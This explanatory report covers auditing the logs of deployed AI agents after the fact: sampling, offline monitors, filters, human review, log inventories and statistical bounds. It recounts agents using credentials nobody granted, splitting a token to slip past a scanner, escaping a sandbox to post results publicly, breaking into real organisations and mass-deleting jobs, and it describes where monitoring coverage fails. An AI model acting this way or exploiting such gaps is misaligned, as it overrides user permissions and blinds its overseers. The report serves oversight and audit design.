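# Auditing the Logs of Deployed AI Agents After the Fact: How to Sample, Who Reviews, and What Is Missed

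## What it means to audit an agent's logs after the fact

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in a loop. It takes an action, such as running a command or opening a web page, reads the result, and continues until it treats the task as finished or something stops it. Companies use agents to write software, run experiments and operate internal systems, often for hours with nobody watching. The software around the agent usually keeps a log. The full record of one run, called a trajectory, contains the instructions, the model's reasoning, its tool calls (requests to use something outside the model, such as a command line), the results of those calls and the final output. A retrospective audit is a review of trajectories after the agent has taken the actions they record.

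Auditing an agent's logs after the fact means looking for harmful actions that nobody noticed at the time and estimating how many the audit missed. Auditors need the estimate because they can't check every record, and people can read far fewer records than a language model can. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026), a paper on catching malicious agents, points out that one agent can produce dozens of records within seconds while hundreds of others run beside it, and concludes that having a language model check every record is impractical.

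### One run, step by step

In a hypothetical case, a developer asks an agent to fix a failing test in a company's billing software. The agent has its own login, which can read only the source code and a test database.

| Step | What happens | What the log holds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The task arrives | The instruction to make the invoice export test pass; a list of what the agent may use; the model version; the time |
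| 2 | The agent runs the test | Reasoning: look at the error first. Tool call: the test command. Result: access denied to a storage folder |
| 3 | The agent looks for a way in | Reasoning: this login lacks access, asking the developer would hold things up, another key may exist. Tool call: a search of configuration files for keys. Result: a key from a colleague's release script |
| 4 | The agent uses the key | Reasoning: this key should work. Tool call: a copy command with the key attached. Result: the file arrives, from a folder that also holds real customers' invoices |
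| 5 | The agent runs the test again | Tool call: the test command. Result: all tests pass |
| 6 | The agent reports back | Final output: the test lacked an example file, which is now in place |

The final report is true, but it omits the one fact an auditor would care about, which is that the agent used a credential nobody gave it. To see this, a reviewer has to compare the permissions in step 1 with the key in step 4. Step 3 is easy to pass over because agents search files constantly, and the command in step 4 is ordinary apart from the key. Even after making the comparison, the reviewer cannot tell from this log whether the colleague had told the team that anyone could use the key.

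*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the UK AI Security Institute and several other evaluators, lists what a log can include: the model's inputs, its outputs (including reasoning), the environment's responses, and metadata such as timestamps and error codes. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers also record the plans an agent rejected and how retrieved information influenced its decisions. In the billing case, the rejected plan was to ask the developer, which shows that the agent had a permitted route and passed it up to save time.

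*How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering account from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes a real case. An agent hit an authentication error partway through a task and began searching environment variables and configuration files for other access tokens. Anthropic calls this overeager behaviour and finds it tricky to catch because the agent's reasoning contains no hostile intent. The agent is trying to solve the user's problem but goes beyond what the user allowed.

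The unit of review is the whole trajectory because a sequence of actions can be harmful even when each one looks acceptable. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case from the company's internal use in which a scanner blocked a model because a command contained an authentication token. The model split the token into two fragments, disguised them, and rejoined them while the program ran, so the complete token never reached the scanner. A reviewer who saw only one of those commands would have seen odd handling of text.

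### From the log to a response

An audit has six stages: logging, selecting what to review, a first reading by a model, filtering that model's flags, human review, and response. Each stage works only on what the previous one passed along, so later stages cannot catch harm that an earlier one missed. Few companies have publicly described such a pipeline. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, cites only two known examples: OpenAI, which monitors its internal coding agents, and Anthropic. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update*, published in April 2026 with the model Claude Mythos Preview, has enough figures to follow a trajectory through most of these stages.

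Reviewers can audit a run after the fact only if it was logged. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of a later company document, describes how an employee whose AI use the company did not log gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. A sub-agent deleted a large number of jobs, and staff learned of the incident from the deletion itself. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but cannot confirm this because there is no monitoring record.

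Auditors then choose what to review. Random selection gives every trajectory in a group the same chance of review. Risk-weighted selection takes a larger share of the traffic where harm is more likely or would be more severe. Anomaly-based selection picks out unusual runs. Anthropic's April pipeline weighted by risk. One of its monitors reviewed 25% of the exchanges in which an agent on the most common internal coding set-ups took an action, and 0.2% of other internal programmatic traffic that showed signs of tool use. The 0.2% rate applied only to exchanges that another monitor had not already flagged.

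The first reader is normally an offline monitor, an AI model that reads logged trajectories after the fact and flags suspicious ones. It can misinterpret those logs. Anthropic tested newer offline monitors on its 2026 incidents, in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. The monitors missed one incident because the agent's written reasoning led them to treat the target as simulated.

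A monitor that reads a great deal of traffic raises more flags than people can check, so a filter discards most of them. Anthropic's filter removed 95% of the flags from one monitor and condensed the rest into summaries for a researcher. To test it, staff mixed five transcripts from an internal attack exercise into a day's traffic, and four made it through, though five is too few for a reliable estimate. The filter also missed two real incidents from the same deployment, in which Mythos Preview inadvertently mass-deleted cluster jobs. The monitor flagged the exchanges, but the pipeline never surfaced them. Anthropic thinks the filter probably missed them because it concentrated on a few high-risk kinds of sabotage. GovAI complains that the company publishes how often its monitors flag constructed attacks but not how often those attacks reach a human reviewer, which is the figure an outsider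 would need.

A summary of an agent's logs can omit facts that an auditor needs. *Write Once, Check Many* (2026), which works with condensed ledgers of agent trajectories, warns that a fact missing from the ledger is missing for every later check. It recommends keeping the raw trajectories and having a person read them before any decision with serious consequences.

People then review what remains, on the order of 50 trajectories a week at Anthropic. They can mistakenly dismiss a correct flag. The clearest published example comes from a related kind of review, in which Anthropic checks the environments it uses to train its models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that human reviewers dismissed some flagged environments as false positives, and that flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

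Response is the last stage, and an audit can fail here too if someone reads about a harm and does nothing. Anthropic's staff report strange behaviour on the company's internal chat and decide how much effort to put into investigating it. They may reverse the action, look for similar ones, patch the system or change how they train the model. Anthropic says its staff are less likely to investigate failures that are rare and have no clear path to a major incident, and the company had not evaluated how well its follow-up investigations work.

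### Reviewing afterwards or blocking beforehand

Offline review happens after an agent has acted, whereas a blocking monitor checks an action before it executes and can stop it. One example of a blocking monitor is the auto mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Auto mode lets the agent read files and edit inside the project unchecked, but sends riskier actions to a classifier that receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's reasoning or the tool results. In the billing case, it could have stopped the agent at step 3, since Anthropic built it to block actions such as searching for spare credentials. Such checks are becoming routine. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announces the new default for several of its subscription plans.

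A blocking monitor has to decide quickly, and every mistaken block interrupts somebody's work. In Anthropic's test of a two-stage classifier, the fast first stage blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding a slower second stage, which rechecked the flagged actions, cut mistaken blocks to 0.4% but raised missed dangerous actions to 17%, about nine of the 52 real overeager actions in the test set. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented to it.

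Offline review adds no delay to the agent's work. The reviewer can be slow and expensive, can return to old trajectories when someone thinks of a new question, and can see how the run ended. In the billing case, nobody could know at step 3 what the colleague's key would open, but by step 4 the log shows that the folder held real customers' invoices.

Auditing an agent's logs after the fact cannot undo what the agent did. OpenAI's long-running model was supposed to post some results only to the company's internal chat, but it got around its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and put them on a public GitHub page. Staff closed the posting quickly, but OpenAI acknowledges that outsiders had already seen the method and went on to use it in their own work. Reviewers auditing the logs a month later would have found the same sequence of actions and been able to do even less about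 it.

Some monitoring falls between checking actions before they happen and auditing logs afterwards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes monitoring that aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is too late to stop the first bad action but may be early enough to stop later ones. OpenAI says the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models.

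Offline review also supplies cases for testing the next blocking monitor. Some of the 52 actions in Anthropic's test set came from reviewers who flagged them after the fact.

### Counting hits and misses

Four quantities describe how well a reviewer does, whether the reviewer is a person, a model or a whole pipeline. Suppose an offline monitor reads all of the million trajectories a company has logged, 100 of which are harmful.

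| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 9,999 | 10,079 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 989,901 | 989,921 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

The base rate is the share of all trajectories that are harmful, here 100 in a million, or 0.01%. Recall is the share of harmful trajectories that the monitor flags, 80 of 100, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless trajectories that it flags, 9,999 of 999,900, or 1%. Precision is the share of flagged trajectories that are harmful, 80 of 10,079, or about 0.8%.

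People often confuse the false-positive rate with precision, and the table shows how much they can differ. This monitor flags only 1% of harmless runs, yet more than 99% of its flags are mistaken because there are so many more harmless runs than harmful ones. If 10,000 out of a million runs were harmful, the same monitor's precision would rise to about 45%. The 1% figure is invented but realistic, since Anthropic reports that one of its monitors flagged about 1% of internal traffic.

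At 50 human reviews a week, 10,079 flags would take almost four years. A filter that discards 95% of flags and, as in Anthropic's small test, keeps four in five harmful ones would leave about 504 flags, 64 of them harmful, which would take ten weeks to review. Precision would rise to nearly 13%, but recall would fall from 80% for the monitor alone to 64% for the monitor and filter together, so 36 of the 100 harmful runs would never reach a human reviewer.

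In a real audit, nobody can complete this table. The auditor knows how many runs the monitor flagged and how many it did not, and can check the flagged runs to learn which flags were right. But nothing marks the 20 harmful runs in the second row as different from the 989,901 harmless ones.

### Why rare harms are the hard case

A random sample of logs will usually catch common faults but can easily miss rare ones. If an agent misreports its test results in one run out of 100, a random sample of 1,000 runs should contain about ten examples, and the chance that it contains none is below one in 20,000. If only one run in a million is severely harmful, a sample of the same size has a one in 1,000 chance of including it. Reviewers would have to read half a million runs to have an even chance of coming across that run, and they would still have to recognise it as harmful.

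Real harms can be very rare. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. A random sample of 1,000 of those runs would have had about a 4% chance of including any of the six.

In the *Alignment Risk Update*, Anthropic argues that there is less reason to worry because a model that attacked at all would probably attack more than once, giving the pipeline several chances to catch it. The supporting calculation assumes that the model has many good opportunities to attack and the same small probability of attacking at each. Even when that probability is chosen to make exactly one attack as likely as possible, exactly one occurs about 37% of the time. The other 63% of the time, there are either no attacks or at least two.

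This is weaker than it looks because the 63% includes the cases with no attack, which are 37% of all cases. An auditor looking for harm has nothing to find in those. Among the remaining cases, a single attack is more likely than two or more, at about 58% to 42%. A model that attacked less often would be even less likely to attack again.

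## Establishing which logs exist and which are missing

A sample can include a harmful run only if that run is in the sampling frame, the set of logs the auditor draws from. Before choosing what to review, auditors have to list every place where the company's agents run and find out whether anyone kept a record there and whether they can access it.

Sampling error shrinks as the sample grows and disappears once the auditor has read the whole sampling frame, but reading more of the frame does not correct for a source of logs that was left out of it. In Anthropic's 2026 search of its cybersecurity evaluations, the first frame of 141,006 runs contained six harmful ones, and a seventh, from January, was in a batch that the search had left out. The table gives the chance that a random sample of that frame would have included those six.

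| Runs sampled from the 141,006 | Chance of including at least one of the six | Chance of including the January run |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4% | 0 |
| 10,000 | 36% | 0 |
| 50,000 | 93% | 0 |
| 141,006 | 100% | 0 |

Missing logs also distort any estimate of the total harm, and the auditor can't tell by how much from the logs that exist. Suppose a company's agents complete a million runs in a year and 50,000 of them leave no log. The auditor reads the logs of the other 950,000 and finds 95 harmful runs, or one in 10,000. If harm is equally common in the unlogged runs, they contain about five more harmful runs. If it is 20 times as common, they contain about 100 more, and the audit has missed over half of the harmful runs.

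### How Anthropic's search grew

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a closed test environment and into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts machine-learning models and datasets. Anthropic says it began reviewing its own past cybersecurity evaluations two days later, looking for signs that Claude had reached the internet from environments that should have been sealed. It stopped all such evaluations that day, and by the next day it had found three incidents, the earliest from April. Anthropic managed to reach two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

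The evidence had been in the logs for about three months, and finding it took roughly a day once somebody looked.

This review covered the runs in which Anthropic believed Claude could have obtained internet access. That criterion was unreliable because the company had been wrong about which environments had internet access. Anthropic also relied on an agentic search, in which an AI agent looks through the records, because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose quickly. It later reported that the search had missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff found this set, which contained the fourth incident, in August while assembling material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models and was preparing to investigate the incidents.

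Having to put the records together for an outsider helped with that batch, where a better detector would not have. Other companies can do the same by asking someone who did not build the sampling frame to request the full set of records.

Outsiders can also ask what a sampling frame covers. Casar (2026), a member of the US House of Representatives, wrote to Anthropic on September 2 that it had not fully answered which time period, models and types of evaluation the 141,006 runs covered, or whether it could confirm that the three incidents were the only ones. Anthropic published the fourth incident a week later.

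The four incidents comprised seven runs.

| Model | Runs | What happened | When Anthropic found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Gained administrator access to a third party's machine and read one person's personal information | August, in the batch left out of the first search |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Mistook a real company for a fictional target with nearly the same name and took data from it | July |
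| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious package that 15 real systems installed, then used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's systems | July |
| Internal research model | 1 | Got into one company's application, then stopped after concluding that the target was real | July |

All seven took place in exercises where the model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* names Irregular as the firm that built the exercises. The prompts told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The early Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and repeatedly tried to abandon the task. A fault in Anthropic's setup kept the run going until the model used up its token budget.

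After the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. These included everything from its Frontier Red Team, many evaluations unrelated to security, training environments, and the logs of sub-agents, which are agents launched by another agent. A first pass for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, picked out 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else of similar or worse severity.

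This is far better evidence than the July review, but it covers only one kind of harm. If an agent damaged something inside the company's own network, its transcript might contain no public address, and the first pass would discard it. The first pass would also discard a transcript in which the model had disguised the address, as OpenAI's model disguised its authentication token. The sweep did find the four known incidents, which is mildly reassuring, but its designers already knew what those looked like. The phrase "similar or worse" also leaves room for milder cases. When Anthropic ran monitors over its recent internal evaluations in August, it did find models making use of misconfigured sandboxes, without compromising anything outside them.

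The choice of frame also changes the apparent rate of harm, from one run in 23,500 in the first review to about one in 69 million in the sweep. The rate falls because the larger frame mostly adds runs of other kinds, many of which gave Claude no comparable opportunity to cause harm, and not because Claude behaved better. A rate of harm therefore means little unless the auditor also describes the frame used to calculate it.

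Anthropic had been monitoring its agents throughout this period. By its own account, its security work since the spring had overlooked evaluations, especially third-party ones. It monitored some high-risk evaluations live but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. The company's August 2026 Risk Report nevertheless relies on monitoring to argue that serious misbehaviour would be discovered. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that Anthropic failed to notice three real break-ins until another company's disclosure prompted it to look. The objection is fair, and it applies to what the monitors covered at least as much as to how well they detected problems in what they did cover.

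### An agent without a log and a classifier without a record

The Risk Report, which covers events up to July 15, describes two more gaps. One involved the mass job deletion that staff noticed only from the damage. According to the security blogger's account in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the employee's main agent was following old instructions that made it launch sub-agents with permission checks switched off. The company's monitoring also did not cover these sub-agents, including the one that deleted the jobs.

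One of the two bloggers says that the company did not log the employee's AI use, while the other says only that it did not monitor it. The difference matters a lot for an audit, because auditors can still read logs that were never monitored. Anthropic could not confirm what the agent intended, which suggests that little or nothing usable survived. The company now has blocking controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping their permission checks. But as of the report, its offline monitoring still did not cover every employee or all use of the most sensitive clusters.

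The case is also a reason to take seriously the pessimistic version of the earlier arithmetic. The agent that nobody was watching had an open-ended task, access to sensitive resources and no permission checks. The seven evaluation runs took place in an outside firm's environment, with the usual cyber safeguards deliberately turned off. Places without logging are often ones that somebody set up in a hurry, inherited, or exempted from the normal rules, and they may lack other controls for the same reason, so an auditor shouldn't assume that the missing logs resemble the available ones.

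In the other gap, the conversations were kept but the classifier flags were not recorded. Anthropic runs classifiers that are meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, these did not protect the platforms on which outside contractors talk to the models and rate their answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that this involved roughly 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. A setting intended only for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have flagged. Anyone checking for flags would have found none, the same result as on a platform where nothing was wrong.

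These were mostly conversations rather than agent runs, but the same fault could occur in any monitoring system. Anthropic could repair much of the damage because it had kept the raw transcripts. It used Claude Sonnet 5 to read every human turn from the affected period, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 came from exercises in which people deliberately tried to elicit harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 from the exercises. They found a handful of conversations whose content could be put to either harmless or harmful use, but no clearly concerning misuse.

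The staff read only the conversations that Sonnet 5 had flagged, so the result depends on how many harmful ones it missed. Its 1,197 flags average more than 100 a month. A working classifier of similar sensitivity would have raised flags regularly, if only because staff and testers were using the platform, so eleven months without any should have led Anthropic to check at the time whether the classifier was running.

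An incomplete inventory also contributed to the gap. Anthropic's previous Risk Report, published in February while the setting was still in place, had not considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk. The company has since raised its February assessment from "very low" to "low", and says the discovery makes it more likely that it has missed similar problems.

### Making the inventory

It is better to start the inventory from the model access, credentials, and machines that agents need to run than from the logging system, which will show only what already sends logs to it. Every API key (the credential a program uses to call a model), cluster, and contract with an outside tester has an owner. For each, the auditor should record the owner, which models it can use and what they can do there, who holds the logs, what the logs contain, how long they are kept, and who can turn logging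 off.

The last item matters because an agent may be able to do it. Anthropic says its offline monitoring misses some agent use in ways that a sufficiently aware model could in principle predict, and that there are simple ways to disable the monitoring. When the company asked several of its models to guess the system's most important weaknesses, they did not name these. This is somewhat reassuring, although a model could know of a weakness and not mention it.

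The inventory should record what the company logs separately from what it reviews. Anthropic excludes some non-coding use from offline monitoring but logs most of that traffic, so an auditor could still add it to the sampling frame. thezvi argues against ever creating an unmonitored zone, however harmless it appears, because a model could learn where it is. Even a very low rate of random review would remove the guarantee that activity there goes unseen. In the longer term, Anthropic plans to reach an "eyes on everything" state, gathering the logs of all critical AI development in one place and having AI analyse them.

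Sub-agent logs are easy to miss. The main agent's log may show only that it launched a sub-agent and what the sub-agent reported back, while the sub-agent's actions are recorded in another file or not at all. Each sub-agent therefore needs its own log, with an identifier that links it to the agent that launched it. The auditor can then compare the number of launches in the main logs with the number of sub-agent logs. If there are 5,000 launches and 4,100 sub-agent logs, 900 logs are missing, and the launching agents' logs show where to start looking for them.

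Agents can also influence one another through files that belong to no single run. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the company's document, recounts an experiment in which several Claude agents shared a notebook while searching for training data that looked harmless but would make a model misbehave. One agent became uneasy about the task, decided to refine existing techniques instead of looking for new ones, and wrote this in the notebook. Later agents did the same. The automated scores looked normal, and three days passed before someone wondered why progress was slow and opened the notebook. An auditor with only the later agents' trajectories might see the change in behaviour but not its source, so shared notebooks, message boards and memory files also belong on the list.

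When a model's supplier works with an outside partner, the records may be split between them. The supplier can keep the requests it receives and the replies it sends, while the partner holds the network logs and the state of the test environment. In July the UK AI Security Institute ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times across several models, and in ten runs an agent acted against real targets on the live internet. Claude Mythos 5 took most of those actions. Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts when it published its Risk Report in August.

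Anthropic has since asked partners who test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow a set of practices. These include isolating the environment, testing it beforehand, telling the model what is in scope, and monitoring the model's reasoning, actions and network activity live. The published practices do not require partners to keep the resulting logs for any length of time or to hand them over, so a company that wants to audit its partners' runs later needs to put both requirements in the contract. The contract should also name network logs specifically, because even one outbound connection from a supposedly sealed environment is suspicious, whatever the model wrote about it. Casar asked Anthropic whether anyone had collected such logs for the evaluations and who was responsible for reading them.

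Agents on a developer's own computer pose a similar problem on a smaller scale. The model's supplier may see the requests, but the commands run on the developer's computer, and the full trajectory may exist only there until someone deletes it. If the developer uses a personal account, the employer may have no record at all. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* suggests having the script that launches the agent first write the task's identifier, the launch settings and the target folder to an append-only file. This entry proves that a run took place, though not what the agent did, and the auditor can then ask for the rest.

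### How long the logs last

An agent's logs may be gone by the time anyone wants to audit them. Some of Anthropic's business customers have agreements under which the company retains none of their data, so only the customer can carry out a retrospective audit, and only if it kept its own logs. Anthropic is now moving towards keeping data for 30 days on its most capable models. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* gives the company's reason, which is that some attacks look harmless in any single request and become visible only across many. Anthropic says that looking across requests has helped it catch several attacks on customers through compromised accounts or keys. The blogger expects some heavily regulated customers to leave because of the change.

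Thirty days of logs is enough to connect requests within one campaign but short for an audit prompted by later news. Anthropic found the January incident in August, at least six months after the run, and found the contractor gap eleven months after the gap opened. If it had deleted those transcripts after 30 days, it would have had almost nothing to search in either case.

The EU's AI Act explicitly requires logging only for systems that it classes as high-risk, such as AI that screens job applicants or assesses people's creditworthiness. Article 12 requires these systems to be capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require a system's provider and the organisation using it to keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose. The minimum is six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise.

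These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of what they are used for, such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to systems built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

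Even then, the Act will leave most of the logs discussed here to the company's discretion. A coding agent inside a software firm would not normally count as high-risk. The Act also exempts research and testing before a system reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. Article 12 does not specifically require the reasoning text or a complete list of tool calls, so an auditor could be unable to reconstruct a run even when the system complies. A company that kept its logs for exactly six months would have deleted the January transcript before anyone at Anthropic found it. For an audit like this one, a year is a more sensible minimum wherever privacy law and contracts allow.

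### Checking the logs against the bills

To check whether an inventory is complete, an auditor can compare the logs with a record that someone else keeps for another purpose. Billing records work well because suppliers charge for models by the token, a short piece of text that the model reads or writes, so they count tokens whether or not the customer's logging works. The second record has to be independent because a single setting can disable both a safeguard and the evidence that it is off, as happened in the contractor gap.

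The auditor picks one week and, for each API key, compares the number of tokens the supplier billed, the number in the stored logs, and the number in the logs the audit can draw from. For a hypothetical company, the result might look like this, in millions of tokens.

| Where the agents ran | Billed | Logged | In the audit's frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' coding agents | 40,000 | 39,600 | 39,600 |
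| Nightly software tests | 6,000 | 5,940 | 0 |
| Outside evaluator | 3,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Research cluster | 1,000 | 600 | 600 |
| Total | 50,000 | 46,140 | 40,200 |

The company has logged 92% of its usage overall, but it has no logs for the outside evaluator, so the auditor has to ask whether the evaluator kept its own. The nightly tests have good logs that somebody left out of the audit, much as Anthropic's first search left out a batch, and these are easy to add. The research cluster is the most worrying because 40% of its usage has no log, and the logs for the rest don't show why. Unlogged sub-agents would be a good first guess.

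A gap of 1% may just reflect failed requests or clocks in different time zones, but it can also include real runs that were never logged. The coding agents' missing 400 million tokens would be enough for 200 runs of two million tokens each. If the supplier gives every request an identifier, the auditor should match the identifiers to the logs one by one to find which requests have no log.

Token bills can also reveal misuse of an API key. In April, an outside tip led Anthropic to contractors who had exploited a flaw to get a key and were using the company's models, including Mythos Preview, outside their assigned work. The access had been open for several weeks. Comparing each key's usage with its owner's assigned work every week might have exposed them sooner, if they used the key heavily enough to stand out.

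Bills don't cover models that a company runs on its own hardware, so the auditor needs the cluster's records of which processors were busy and when, to compare with the list of known jobs. This comparison is also the best chance of finding agents that nobody meant to start. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes from a study of internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small deployment of agents running without human knowledge. No team would list such agents in an inventory, but they would still use processors. If a cluster was busy for 10,000 processor-hours in a week and its known jobs account for 9,200, someone has to find out what used the other 800.

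## Drawing a random sample and working out what it can prove

Once the auditor knows which logs exist, the simplest way to choose among them is at random. The auditor doesn't need a theory about which logs show harm, and can calculate how likely the sample was to include one of them.

The draw has to be random. Taking every hundredth run can fail if a scheduled job fills the same place in each hundred. It is safer to have a program generate a random number for each run after it ends and select the run if the number is below the sampling rate. If a selected log turns out to be unreadable, the auditor should count it as missing and not replace it with another, because runs with unreadable logs may differ from the rest. People who refuse a test in a medical survey can differ in the same way. In an HIV survey that Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) use as an example in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator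 for outcome misclassification*, 19 of 244 pregnant participants refused, and they were younger and better educated on average than those who agreed.

### The chance of catching at least one harmful run

Suppose K of the runs in the frame are harmful, and the auditor selects each run with probability s, the sampling rate. Any one harmful run escapes selection with probability 1 − s. Because the program decides on each run separately, all K escape with probability (1 − s)^K. The chance that the sample includes at least one is therefore:

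1 − (1 − s)^K

The table applies this to four sampling rates that *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* lists for different kinds of internal traffic. Anthropic samples single exchanges at these rates, but the table's figures are for an auditor who samples whole runs at the same rates.

| Sampling rate | 1 harmful run | 7 harmful runs | 100 harmful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 0.02% | 0.14% | 2% |
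| 0.2% | 0.2% | 1.4% | 18% |
| 5% | 5% | 30% | 99% |
| 25% | 25% | 87% | almost 100% |

Anthropic's 2026 incidents included seven harmful Claude runs. According to the blogger, the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its misalignment risk rating all happened on traffic that the company samples at a rate of 0.2%. An auditor sampling at that rate would almost certainly have missed all seven runs. To have a 95% chance of including at least one, the auditor would have to read about 35% of the frame.

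A random sample is also much more likely to include at least one harmful run than to include them all. At a 25% sampling rate, it would contain fewer than two of the seven on average, but that may be enough, because an auditor who has seen one can search the remaining logs for others like it.

Financial auditors call this discovery sampling. In an example from *Statistical Sampling*, a guide by the US Congress's audit office (GAO), 500 records contain five errors, and a sample of 225 has a 95% chance of including at least one. The formula also gives 95% for this sampling rate of 45%.

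The calculation so far assumes that the reviewer recognises every harmful run. If the reviewer's recall is r, each harmful run has probability s·r of being both selected and recognised, so the chance of at least one finding becomes 1 − (1 − s·r)^K. With seven harmful runs and a 25% sampling rate, a recall of 80% lowers that chance from 87% to 79%.

The value of r has to cover every stage up to the person who confirms the harm. In the earlier worked example, r was 64% for the monitor and filter, which lowers the chance to 70%.

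The formula also assumes that the reviewer's misses are independent, which is often wrong. When Anthropic tested an offline monitor on its incidents, the monitor flagged about half of Claude Opus 4.7's actions during its attack but only about 1% of Claude Mythos 5's. Suppose there is a one in five chance that a reviewer will misread every example of a certain type of harm. Sampling more examples doesn't reduce that chance. The chance of catching at least one of the seven at a 25% rate would then be 69%, and reading every log could not raise it above 80%.

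### What a clean sample shows

A random sample will often contain no severe harm, but it would be a mistake to report the rate as zero. According to a National Academies text on statistics in auditing, when a sample contains no errors, the estimated standard deviation is also zero. An auditor who used the ordinary formula would therefore report a rate of 0% with a margin of error of zero.

A better approach is to calculate how common harmful runs would have to be for a sample with none to be surprising. If a share p of all runs is harmful, the chance that n randomly chosen runs are all harmless is (1 − p)^n. *Number of Samples Required to Detect Violations with Predefined Probabilities* (2020), from the US Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), uses the same formula to decide how many samples inspectors need.

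Taking 5% as the threshold for surprise, the auditor solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This result, called the rule of three, is the 95% upper bound on the rate of harm when n reviews find none. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, for samples of more than 30 patients.

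If reviewers read a random sample of 3,000 runs and find no harmful ones, the upper bound on the rate of harmful runs is 0.1%. If the sample was drawn from 10 million runs, as many as 10,000 could still be harmful.

A reviewer who misses some harmful runs weakens the result further. If a fraction p of runs are harmful and the reviewer has recall r, each review finds harm with probability p·r. The upper bound of 3/n then applies to p·r, so the bound on p is 3/(n·r). At 50% recall, the same 3,000 clean reviews are consistent with up to 20,000 harmful runs.

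The size of the frame has little effect on the number of reviews needed. To rule out a rate of 0.1% with 95% confidence and a perfect reviewer, an auditor needs about 2,600 reviews in a frame of 10,000 runs, 2,950 in a frame of 100,000, and 3,000 in a frame of 10 million. GAO says a sample does not always have to be a certain percentage of the population. An outsider therefore learns very little from a company's claim that it reviews 1% of its runs unless the company also says how many runs it reviewed.

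But the larger the frame, the more harmful runs a given rate represents. A company with 10 million runs might decide that it can tolerate at most 100 harmful ones. That is one in 100,000, and ruling out a higher rate would take 300,000 clean reviews.

The 95% means that if the true rate were at or above the bound, a clean sample would turn up at most 5% of the time. It doesn't make the bound a good estimate of the true rate. Suppose one platform has had 3,000 clean reviews and another has had 300. Their upper bounds are 0.1% and 1%, but this tenfold gap comes only from the number of reviews and doesn't show that the second platform is more dangerous.

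Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that upper bounds can cause this problem when people use them in later calculations. They prefer a Bayesian method, which starts with a prior (a range of plausible rates, weighted by how likely each seems) and updates it with the sample. The prior matters a lot when the sample contains no harm. After the same 3,000 clean reviews, two standard priors meant to express ignorance give expected totals of about 3,300 and 1,700 harmful runs among the 10 million. A prior equivalent to one harmful run in 20,000 earlier reviews gives about 435.

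I would trust the last figure only if the earlier reviews covered similar agents doing similar work.

Finding one harmful run in a sample proves that harm exists and is worth investigating, but it is weak evidence of how common the harm is. One harmful run in a sample of 3,000 is compatible with anything from about 84 to 18,600 harmful runs among 10 million. GAO is therefore wrong to tell auditors who find one error that the error rate must be at least as high as the rate they set out to rule out. *Coordinated surveillance system under the One Health approach for cross‐border pathogens*, a text on monitoring animal and human disease, states that one positive result does not show that a disease is above the chosen threshold.

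### Actions, runs, accounts or projects

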